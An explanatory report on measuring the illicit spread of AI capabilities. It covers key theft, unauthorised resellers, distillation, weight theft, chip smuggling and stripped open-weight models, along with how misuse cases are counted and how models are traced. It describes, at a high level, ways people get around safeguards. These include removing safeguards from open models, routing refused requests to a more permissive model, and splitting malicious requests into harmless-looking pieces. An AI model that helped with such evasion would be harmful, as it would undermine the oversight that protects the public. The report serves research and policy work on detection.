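# Measuring the diffusion of dangerous AI capabilities through illicit channels

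## What spreads, through which channels, and what can be counted

A handful of companies make the most capable AI models, and they try to control who uses them. Most keep the model on their own servers and sell access. They make customers agree to terms, refuse service in some countries, and train the model to turn down harmful requests, such as for help breaking into a hospital's network. The United States government also restricts exports of the most powerful chips for training and running such models. People get around all of these limits. They steal access or buy it from unauthorised middlemen, copy one model's abilities into another, smuggle chips, and strip the safeguards from models that anyone can download. Governments and companies want to know how much of this happens, but nobody can count it directly because the people doing it hide. They have only scattered cases that somebody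 happened to catch and some methods for inferring the rest, many of them borrowed from the study of guns and wildlife trafficking.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or developing a weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats even an impressive skill as dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm.

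Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more people or organisations, and much of it is lawful. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi 2.5, a model that anyone could download without breaking a rule. Lawfare reported that independent evaluators found it competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with the best American models of about two months earlier, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An illicit channel is a route that breaks a law, an export control or a provider's terms. Some of these breaches are much more serious than others. A student in Shanghai who pays a middleman for chatbot access has broken a company's terms, while a trader who ships restricted chips to the same city may go to prison.

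### Access, possession and harm

Access to a model, the means to run or build one, and the ability to cause harm with it are distinct but easily confused.

Access means that a person can send requests to a model and get answers back. Software does this through an API (application programming interface), using a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the paying account. The provider can log the requests and cancel the key. Possession means holding the model itself or the equipment to make one. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run it without a provider. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of openness, from models that outsiders cannot access to models published with all their data and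 code. Chat apps and API access fall in between, followed by open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight.

Few malicious actors need to build their own AI models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that in the near term only highly capable states will use AI to its full potential in advanced cyber operations, and that most other groups will use or repurpose existing models.

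Causing harm takes more than access to a model. CSIS uses "gate" for the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and "ladder" for everything the actor can use to reach it, including money, expertise, materials and staff. AI supplies some of these resources. A model may explain uranium enrichment to someone who owns no centrifuge, but that person is still far from building a bomb. Evidence from biology is consistent with this. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that model access had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what current ones can do.

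Cyberattacks happen entirely online, so a model can help with more of the steps than it can for bioweapons. A count of people with illicit access to a model might therefore be a tolerable guide to the danger of cyberattacks but a poor one to the danger of bioweapons.

### The channels

The simplest diversion is the theft of keys or accounts, which breaks the criminal law as well as the provider's terms. The thief and the owner can both use a stolen key until somebody cancels it. The owner is billed for the thief's use, so the theft leaves a trace in the bill as well as in the provider's logs, which record what the thief asked for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes intruders who took a firm's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations,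 including a French retail chain. Stolen keys also supply underground services. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* gives the example of a toolkit that was advertised as purpose-built for attackers but ran on public models such as Google's Gemini.

A reseller sells access to a provider's model without the provider's permission. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but developers there buy it from resellers they call transfer stations. Qian (2026) explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that a server outside the country forwards the customer's request as its own and returns the answer. Some merchants register the accounts in bulk, and others supply phone numbers or payment cards. Hardly any operator handles more than one or two of these steps, so banning one leaves the others in business. Reselling violates the provider's terms and Chinese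 rules on unregistered AI services, though the authorities seldom punish small operators. The business is hardly secret. An occupant of a Beijing office building told The Information that six of the roughly 30 tenants there were in the business (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

Evidence of resale is split among several parties. The provider sees a busy account but not the people using it. The reseller can keep those users' messages, and payment companies see the transactions. Anyone can read the advertisements and prices. According to Qian, the customers include professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary software developers, so the size of this market alone is a poor measure of dangerous use.

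Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is illicit when it breaks the provider's terms or access limits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) acknowledges that the technique is ordinary and that Google sells tools for it. But distilling Gemini without permission violates Google's terms, even from a genuine, paid account. Anthropic defines illicit distillation more narrowly, as a covert campaign on an industrial scale. Companies applying these two definitions to the same traffic would report different totals.

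Distillation leaves the teacher model unchanged and gives the student an imperfect copy of some of its abilities. The provider may notice a pattern in its logs. Google found one campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. But Anthropic found that some labs buy transcripts from third parties, including resellers who saved their customers' conversations, and in those cases the provider's logs show only the customers' requests. Anthropic also reports that its safeguards do not carry over to the student, and that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber tasks even if the harvested conversations barely touched them. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, so independent replication of that last finding would be useful. If the lab publishes the student's weights, further spread is mostly lawful.

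Stealing a model's weights is illegal and gives the thief the whole model at once. The owner still has the original, so the evidence is in the company's network records, where its security staff, or perhaps an intelligence agency, might find it. Outsiders see nothing if the thief keeps the file private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful theft would be hard to notice. The closest case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta let researchers apply for the weights in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms, according to *AI governance challenges part 3* from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG).

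Chip smuggling is the only channel that moves a physical object. United States export controls require a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade them by buying through intermediaries and misstating the goods' final destination. Each chip can be in only one data centre at a time, has limited computing capacity, and eventually wears out. Smuggled chips also leave records that customs officers know how to read, namely invoices, shipping declarations and serial numbers. Manufacturers, distributors and export-control agencies can see some of these records, but AI providers usually see none. Chips vary greatly in power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity.

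Open-weight models with their safeguards removed fit the word "illicit" least well. Downloading such a model is usually lawful, and altering it often is too, although some licences restrict what users may do. The developer released the weights deliberately, so the first illicit act may be using the model to commit a crime. Bengio and colleagues stress that safeguards are far easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that a developer cannot recall a release. Hosting sites can delete a copy, which stops casual users, but determined users will find it elsewhere.

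The altered models are visible on public sites, but developers have no record of their use on private computers. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a London defence institute, finds that most documented criminal activity so far has involved closed models. The missing records make this finding harder to interpret, because closed models are the ones companies monitor. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones for that reason. Investigators who start from the victim have a better chance of detecting such attacks. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker draws partly on break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigated, and such evidence does not depend on whose model the attacker used.

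People can also switch between channels. The NCSC said in November 2026 that attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or access through illegal resellers, as reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. If providers shut down the resellers and the attackers moved to open models, measured resale would fall even though the attacks continued.

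### Copying and moving

Researchers who study illicit trades usually assume that goods move. A stolen gun leaves one owner and reaches another, so a hundred stolen guns arm at most a hundred people at a time. A dose of a drug is gone once somebody takes it. Because each item can be in only one place, researchers can learn something about quantity from thefts and seizures.

For AI, the number of diversions is a poorer guide to the number of users than it is for guns. Suppose there are *D* diversions, and diversion *i* ends up serving *r<sub>i</sub>* users at a time. The number of users served is then *r<sub>1</sub>* + *r<sub>2</sub>* + … + *r<sub>D</sub>*. With guns, each *r* is at most one, so the total cannot exceed *D*. With a shared account, *r* may run to dozens until the provider notices and cancels the account. With stolen weights, *r* is limited only by the hardware available to run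 copies, and nobody can revoke access, so one theft of weights could matter more than ten thousand stolen keys.

CFG mentions 3D-printed firearms as a parallel, which holds up to a point. A design file can be copied freely, but each gun still takes a printer, material and time. Large models similarly need chips, which is one reason to count smuggled chips alongside leaked software. This constraint is much weaker for small models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models with their safeguards removed, found that 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home graphics cards and laptops.

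The count can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic says the Chinese lab Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day distillation campaign. It also found that a single account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. The campaign used far more accounts, but the relay gave more separate parties access to the model.

### Stock, flow and use

Stock is how much of something exists on a given date, flow is how much arrives in a month or a year, and use is what people do with it. The survey by 10a Labs has figures for all three. Between January 2024 and March 2026, its researchers found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. These are counts of repositories, the site's public folders, so the number of distinct models is smaller. The counts are also a rough measure of stock. One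 account with 936 of the copies vanished from the site after the researchers had collected their data, which reduced the stock on Hugging Face but not the stock on people's hard drives.

New originals averaged about 89 a month until November 2025, when a tool that automated the work came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards. To measure use, the researchers looked at GitHub, a site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications built on altered models. They classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New applications rose from around 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Their growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the jump in new models, so counts of new models alone would have given the wrong date for it. 10a Labs attributes the acceleration to easier distribution. Published applications are only a sign of use, since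 nobody knows how many people run them, or for what.

The right measure depends on the decision. An export-control agency needs the flow of chips by route to decide where to send inspectors, but it needs the stock of chips to judge how much computing power a country has built up. Regulators considering a limit on open releases need to know the stock of models, because holding back one more achieves little if equally capable ones are already on thousands of computers. Providers need to know about use to decide which accounts to ban and which capabilities to reserve for vetted customers. Anthropic concluded from its own biology cases that it could safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. RUSI wants Britain to settle how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before the use of these models in serious crime becomes routine,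 and ministers cannot judge from download counts how close that is.

### From cases to figures

Much of the evidence on the hidden part of this traffic starts from cases. A case is one recorded episode of misuse or diversion, counted by a stated rule, and the choice of rule can change the total considerably. For example, one customer of the relay that Anthropic found had used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The relay is one case if the rule counts accounts, but more than a dozen if it counts customers. Either rule works if it is applied consistently.

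The point of diversion is the moment and place at which access, weights or chips left authorised hands. For the relay, it was probably the opening of the account under a randomly generated email address. An origin is established when investigators find, to a stated standard of evidence, which model somebody used and where it was diverted. Anthropic used its logs to identify the model as its own Opus 5 and to tie the operator's logins to an account farm that it had already banned. Police who seize a laptop with an altered open model on it may be able to name the model but never learn which of many identical copies it came from. Some cases have too little evidence even to try, so a case is called traceable only if it may have enough for an investigator to find the origin. The origin share is the number of cases with an established origin divided by the number of traceable cases.

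Figures built from what authorities or companies caught, such as seizures, bans or indictments, are interdiction-based measures. They depend on enforcement effort, meaning the staff, tools, rules and attention that a state or company spends on finding cases. The detection rate is the fraction of all real cases that somebody catches and records, so

recorded cases = real cases × detection rate.

A hundred recorded cases could mean 200 real ones if half are detected, or 10,000 if 1% are. The detection rate and the real total are never recorded, and the published cases may be only a selection of the recorded ones. Anthropic describes the cases in its threat report as its most notable and novel, and says they are not typical of misuse.

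## Collecting and counting misuse cases

The published cases of AI misuse are those that someone noticed and decided to disclose. AI companies supply the most detailed cases. Others come from security firms, police, regulators, court records and public databases, and each source misses different things.

### Who finds a case and who publishes it

AI companies can often read what the user asked for, which gives them an advantage over everyone else. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Many of the investigations began inside the company, including one that started when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya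 virus. Outsiders prompted other investigations. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence abroad, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

The company then chooses what to publish, and some misuse never reaches that stage. Some customers use services with zero data retention, which keep none of their messages, and the platform behind the chikungunya request used one to hide its content. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods asked Claude for price enquiries and tender documents, which each looked mundane on their own. Misuse can also continue where the provider can't see it. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning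 the consultant's account did not stop it.

Security firms that respond to break-ins can find cases that involve any company's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 tracker describes criminals who planned a mass break-in using a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes from the style of their code that an AI model helped them find the flaw, but doubts that the model was Gemini. A search of Gemini's logs alone would probably have missed this case. Responders may also miss AI's role in a break-in, because they recover the attacker's tools more often than the attacker's conversations with a model. Their clients may not want a case made public, and responders aren't called to break-ins that victims never notice.

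Police files usually begin with a complaint, and a regulator's files often begin with a notice from an organisation that has lost data. The victim may not know that a model wrote the scam message or the malware, and the offence is fraud or hacking either way. This is probably one reason why Bengio and colleagues find limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images are, although they consider the use of AI for these purposes well documented.

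Court records can hold better evidence because the defence can challenge it, but they cover only people who have been identified and brought to court. That leaves out many of the users in Anthropic's report. One of them appears to have been a municipal cyber police unit in China, which the Chinese authorities are unlikely to prosecute.

The public databases one might use to count misuse cases depend heavily on the press. People submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, and its editors group the reports that concern the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor that uses software to write summaries and assign labels. It labels an event an "incident" if AI has led to harm and a "hazard" if harm could plausibly follow.

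These labels can be inconsistent. The OECD entry *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* describes engineers who flew hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. It is based on eight press articles, most of which describe the same events. The software labelled four of the articles as hazard, two as incident and two as "complementary information", meaning background. The incident labels depend on counting the evasion of export controls as a harm in itself, and the hazard labels do not.

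A database entry may also add no new evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that had promoted a dubious research institute. The OECD's database entry, *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), is based on an article about the ban. Both describe the same case, which the database would probably not include if OpenAI had not announced the ban.

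### Why a collection of cases gives no frequency

Anthropic's collection is good evidence that certain kinds of misuse occur. Its five biology cases establish that researchers in places where Claude is unavailable have used Claude through disguised access for work on dangerous viruses and toxins, though one sound case would have been enough to establish this. The company knows of no earlier instance in which a private firm publicly shared evidence of potential biological weapons misuse on its own platform.

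It is a poor guide to how often they happen. The report has nine case studies of influence operations and only one of a scam, a network of dating apps. Nobody should conclude that influence operations are nine times as common as scams. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable, not because they were typical. Allowing for that choice adds one more factor to the formula for recorded cases:

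published cases = real cases × detection rate × publication rate,

where the publication rate is the fraction of detected cases that the company chooses to describe. Suppose there were 20 influence operations, and Anthropic detected 90% of them and published half of those. That gives nine. Suppose there were also 10,000 scams, and it detected 10% of them and published one in a thousand of those. That gives one. These inputs are invented, but nothing in the report rules them out.

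The biology section does include something closer to a count. Anthropic reviewed a month of use linked to institutions of hostile states and identified about 35 separate research efforts, mainly routine civilian science. A search of a fixed group over a fixed period can be useful because the company can repeat it with the same method and compare the results. Anthropic does not say how many accounts the search covered or how many of the 35 efforts were worrying, so readers cannot work out a rate.

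### Comparing the companies' reports

Adding up several companies' reports does not produce a total either, because the companies report different things. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two "clusters" of accounts that probably originated in China. The August report describes one Russian cluster. Neither gives the number of accounts or the period under review. OpenAI's report of 8 October covers a Russian and an Iranian operation and also omits the number of accounts, according to *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, a story from the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

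Google Threat Intelligence Group's May tracker covers roughly the period since its February edition. But it groups examples by technique, so an example may be a hacking group, a piece of malware or a method of getting anonymous access to models. It also includes attacks on AI software, in which AI is the target rather than the tool. The executive summary gives no total for any of these.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives a running total of over 40 networks "disrupted and reported" since February 2024. This excludes any networks that OpenAI banned without reporting, and there may be many. OpenAI's earlier *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) described its contents as only "a sample of case studies".

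The number of cases per report is no better as a measure of the trend. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* contained ten cases, while the reports of June, August and October 2026 contained two, one and two. The drop is more likely to have come from OpenAI publishing shorter reports, on one or two operations at a time, than from a collapse in misuse.

### Choosing the unit

People compiling misuse cases can set rules so that two people who read the same reports arrive at the same number, but they cannot fill in what the reports leave out. The choice of counting unit often affects that number the most.

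One person in rural Bangladesh ran a program that had Claude write fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The person rotated through 29 accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Each batch the program ran produced 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 batches. Depending on the unit chosen, the same activity could therefore be counted as one operation, 29 accounts, about 100 batches, at least 300 stories or at least 1,500 headlines.

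The unit also decides which operations dominate a total, as four cases from the same report illustrate.

| Operation in Anthropic's report | Accounts | Targets | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | Unknown | At least 300 false stories |
| Dating apps with AI personas | Not stated | At least 25,000 people | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
| Alibaba's distillation of Claude | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | One company | Over 151 million exchanges |
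| Break-ins at European political organisations and their suppliers | Stolen keys | 42 organisations | Not stated |

Alibaba dominates a count of accounts, and the dating apps dominate a count of victims. A count of fraudulent accounts would miss the break-ins, because a lone hacktivist carried them out using other people's stolen keys.

The number of accounts may also reflect an attacker's habits more than the harm done. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation to make one small improvement to the malware, and then moved to another account. A less cautious developer could have done the same work from a single account.

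The operation is usually the best unit for tracking diffusion, because it corresponds to a person or group with an aim. However, it can be unclear where one operation ends and another begins. Of Anthropic's nine influence cases, one combines four separate operations at Russian state media and another combines three at Iranian institutions. Counting these separately raises the total from nine to 14. Either number is defensible, so the compiler has to write down the counting rule (for example, that the same operator with the same aim makes one operation) and record accounts, victims and requests in separate columns.

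### Dates, outcomes and duplicates

A case can have several dates. A French advertising agency registered the domains for about 70 fake news sites in mid-2025, and that September the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic published its account of the operation a year later. Dating cases by publication would place every case in that report in September 2026, creating a spike unrelated to when the misuse happened. The date of the first known activity is better for tracking the spread of a capability. But counts for the latest months will then always look low because many cases have not yet been reported, so a fall at the end of the series may disappear when later reports are published.

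A count also needs a rule for whether to include failed attempts. The hacktivist pursued 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 of them, so including attempts makes the total up to three times larger. Success also depends on whether the unit is the request or the whole operation. An Iranian user of free accounts made openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten. The user then broke the work into harmless-looking pieces and got help with spying software. Counted by open request, this was mostly a failure, even though the user got much of what they wanted.

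A count of operations gives each one the same weight, whatever its effect. One way to deal with this is to record the furthest stage each operation reached: it asked for help, got it, used it, or caused harm with it. A group in Yemen got help from Claude with guidance software for a rocket and fired one in a test that apparently failed, so it reached the third stage. For influence operations, researchers already have the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. OpenAI put the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign from its June report in Category One. CNA reported that OpenAI put the Russian operation from October in Category Five, partly because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly on the operation's claims.

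Duplicates often arise because companies republish their own work. The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign appears in the June report, in the web version of *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), dated 10 June, and on its own page, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), dated 1 June. Software that collects web pages could easily record the campaign as three cases.

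Some operators also return after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) covers a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a scam network from one of its 2025 reports. Someone compiling cases can record each as one operation with two episodes, which counts each group once and still shows that the ban did not stop it.

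Duplicates across companies are harder to spot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. The tip about Kenya concerned people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after an earlier ban, so the same operators may be in both companies' records. Names are little help in matching cases because the same group can have several. The Hacker News lists four aliases for the Chinese hacking group APT5 (Bronze Fleetwood, Keyhole Panda, Manganese and UNC2630). Anthropic uses its own codes, though it connects one of them to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group that others have written about. It also publishes web domains and network addresses for many of its cases, which are safer to match on than names.

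Counts based on the operators' own documents can include incidents that never happened or that someone else caused. According to CNA, the Russian operators in the October report asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for.

### Reporting duties

Laws could produce better counts by making companies report incidents under a common definition. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. From 2027, the office must produce an anonymised annual summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, but it does not require the office to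 publish a count.

California's summaries will be official figures, but they will cover only a narrow class of events. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Misuse by a customer counts only if it leads to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Almost nothing in Anthropic's report comes near that threshold. Companies will still decide whether to disclose ordinary misuse and what units to count it in.

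## Establishing where the AI in a case came from

An investigator may want to establish that somebody used AI, which model they used, or where access to that model passed from authorised to unauthorised users. Evidence for one of these is often useless for the others. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found COINBAIT, a set of web pages that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange to collect passwords. Its code contained wordy status messages typical of AI tools and relied on Lovable, a platform that builds websites from written instructions. This is good evidence that the criminals used AI, but it doesn't identify the language model that wrote the code. It also doesn't point to an illicit channel, because the criminals may simply have signed up for Lovable.

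### Logs, payments and seized software

A provider's logs are the best evidence, because they record which model answered, what the user asked and which account paid. They can also show that a user was wrong about which model they were using. Anthropic found that, over ten days, the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and anyone who seized that customer's computer would have concluded that the AI was Kimi.

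Payment and network records help with the third finding because they can link many accounts to one operator, but they tend to identify the reseller better than the customer. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba moved to a second pool, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared payment card or network address would have linked the accounts, but would not have shown which of the three companies sent a given request.

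Investigators can identify a model from captured software, without any logs. HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, contains a fixed prompt that it sends to Gemini. It uses the code Gemini returns to download and run a second piece of malware. Anyone with a copy of HONESTCUE can see which model it calls. The prompt looks like an ordinary programming request, so Google might not have recognised it as malicious from its logs alone.

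If the software also contains a key, the provider can look up the account. But the account may belong to a victim of theft, and some keys are diverted twice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 17 resellers ran on open-source packages, mainly One API and New API. According to Google, attackers regularly harvest keys from these packages. If a reseller obtained a key improperly and a thief then took it from the reseller, the point of diversion is the first step, when the key left authorised hands. The second step should be recorded separately.

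### The chikungunya case

Anthropic's filter blocked the chikungunya request in May 2026. The research in the grant application would alter the virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work can also support vaccine development. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

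Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable. The platform resold access to Claude through a service with zero data retention. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming, through resellers and fake accounts that did leave logs. Anthropic learned from these logs how the platform worked, including a feature that routed requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

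Each party saw only part of this. Anthropic describes what it saw in some detail, and the other rows of the table are inferences from how the platform worked.

| Party | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The blocked request and the developers' programming work | Most of what the scientists asked, and anything the competitor's model answered |
| Zero-retention service | An account and its volume of traffic | The content of past messages |
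| Competitor | The requests that reached its model | That the platform had diverted them from Claude |
| Platform operator | The customers, and which model the platform chose for each request | What Anthropic could read in its logs |
| Scientists | Their own questions and the answers | Possibly, which model had answered |
| Funding body | The finished application | Any record of the models behind it |

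The case has more than one origin. The platform used both Claude and the competitor's model, and the developers and the scientists got access by different routes. A database with a single field for "model" could not record all of this.

Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and later changed the platform to send biology requests to other, more permissive models. A count of biology requests in Claude's logs could therefore have fallen while the research continued.

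### What sellers say

Sellers of AI tools are an unreliable source on which models the tools use. Xanthorox, a toolkit sold on underground forums for writing malware and phishing messages, was advertised as a private AI that ran on its own machines. Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, connected with open-source software. Someone compiling cases from advertisements would have classified Xanthorox as a self-hosted model, for which no provider could have logs, but Google had enough information to find and disable the accounts behind it.

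Resellers can also pass off a weaker model as a stronger one. When Zhang and colleagues asked two resellers for GPT-5, the answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Customers of these resellers may have paid for a frontier model and never received it. Counting them as GPT-5 users would overstate how far its capabilities had spread.

### Detecting AI text and code

Sometimes an investigator has no records, only a scam message or a false news story. A watermark would help. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes a watermark, which a developer deliberately builds into a model or its output, from a fingerprint, which is a trait the model has anyway. But a watermark works only if the developer added it before the text left its servers and the investigator can check for it, so most investigators have to rely on statistical detectors.

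The best detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged one. General-purpose models can also detect AI writing, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports almost no false alarms on 9,687 human documents. One model flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles, but the only evidence that people wrote those articles was that Pangram had classified them as human, so some of the flags may have been correct.

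Missed AI text is a bigger problem. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts, then trained their own detectors, set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the next model's rewrites for 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in a new Meta family. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 detectors together, one for each version, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. A detector may therefore fail just as a new model begins to spread, which is when measuring diffusion is most useful.

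Error rates also depend on what counts as a positive. The detector GPTZero can label a text "mixed" and can attach low confidence to a label. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when mixed and low-confidence labels counted as AI. The study could not estimate how much AI text the detectors missed because nobody knew which applicants had used AI, and people who compile misuse cases have the same problem.

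Using a second detector doesn't solve the problem. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero labelled 108 of Pangram's AI articles human and 10 of its human articles AI. At least one detector was wrong about each of those 118 articles, but the comparison doesn't show which.

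Good results on a benchmark may not carry over to criminal material either, because scam messages and extortion notes are very different from the essays and news stories in most tests. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both products classified 200 human and 200 AI texts without a mistake, though that result is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector that scored well on a common measure of accuracy but labelled most human text from unfamiliar subject areas as machine-written.

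AI-written code is even harder to identify. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million code samples, including machine-written ones from 77 models, and found that detectors performed "far below practical usability", particularly on unfamiliar kinds of code and on code that people and models had written together. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven text detectors on code and found that they transferred poorly. A detector's verdict on malware is therefore a lead to follow up, and shouldn't count as a finding.

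### Identifying a model and its ancestry

If a service is still running, a tester can send it chosen questions and compare the answers with those of known models. Zhang and colleagues did this with a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. To measure its errors, they set up six services, three that ran the model they claimed to run and three that secretly ran another. LLMmap wrongly flagged a mismatch at the accurately labeled services in 3% of checks and missed the substitutes in 5%. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers could come from the same model, had corresponding error rates of 4.67% and 18.67%. LLMmap then found a mismatch at 11 of 24 real endpoints, each offering one model through one of three resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model is running.

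A test for whether models are related can look more reliable on the pairs used to develop it than it is on new ones. AI services often report how many tokens, or word fragments, a text contains, and related models might be expected to have similar counts. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, found a cut-off that sorted 12 pairs of models perfectly into related and unrelated, then applied it unchanged to 12 new pairs. Only six of the new pairs returned enough data to judge, and the test recognised two of the four related pairs among them. Chen recorded the other six as having no valid measurement rather than as unrelated, and case records need to make the same distinction.

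Investigators who have a model may also want to know whether someone made it by modifying another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave pairs of models the same random prompts and checked whether they produced the same next token more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the test identified as related were related, and it found 80–90% of all related pairs. Models trained on similar data can cause false alarms, and heavy retraining can hide a real link. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

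Another approach is to produce a shortlist of possible relatives. In one experiment in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), two of 50 candidates were true relatives. The method's lists averaged 2.1 names, with 96% coverage of the true relatives. A shortlist may be enough to direct an investigation, though not to accuse anyone.

Stolen weights and distillation require different tests. Someone who has the weights of both models can compare them directly, as in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026). But a distilled student inherits no weights from its teacher, so that paper counts the two as unrelated. A weight comparison could therefore miss illicit distillation.

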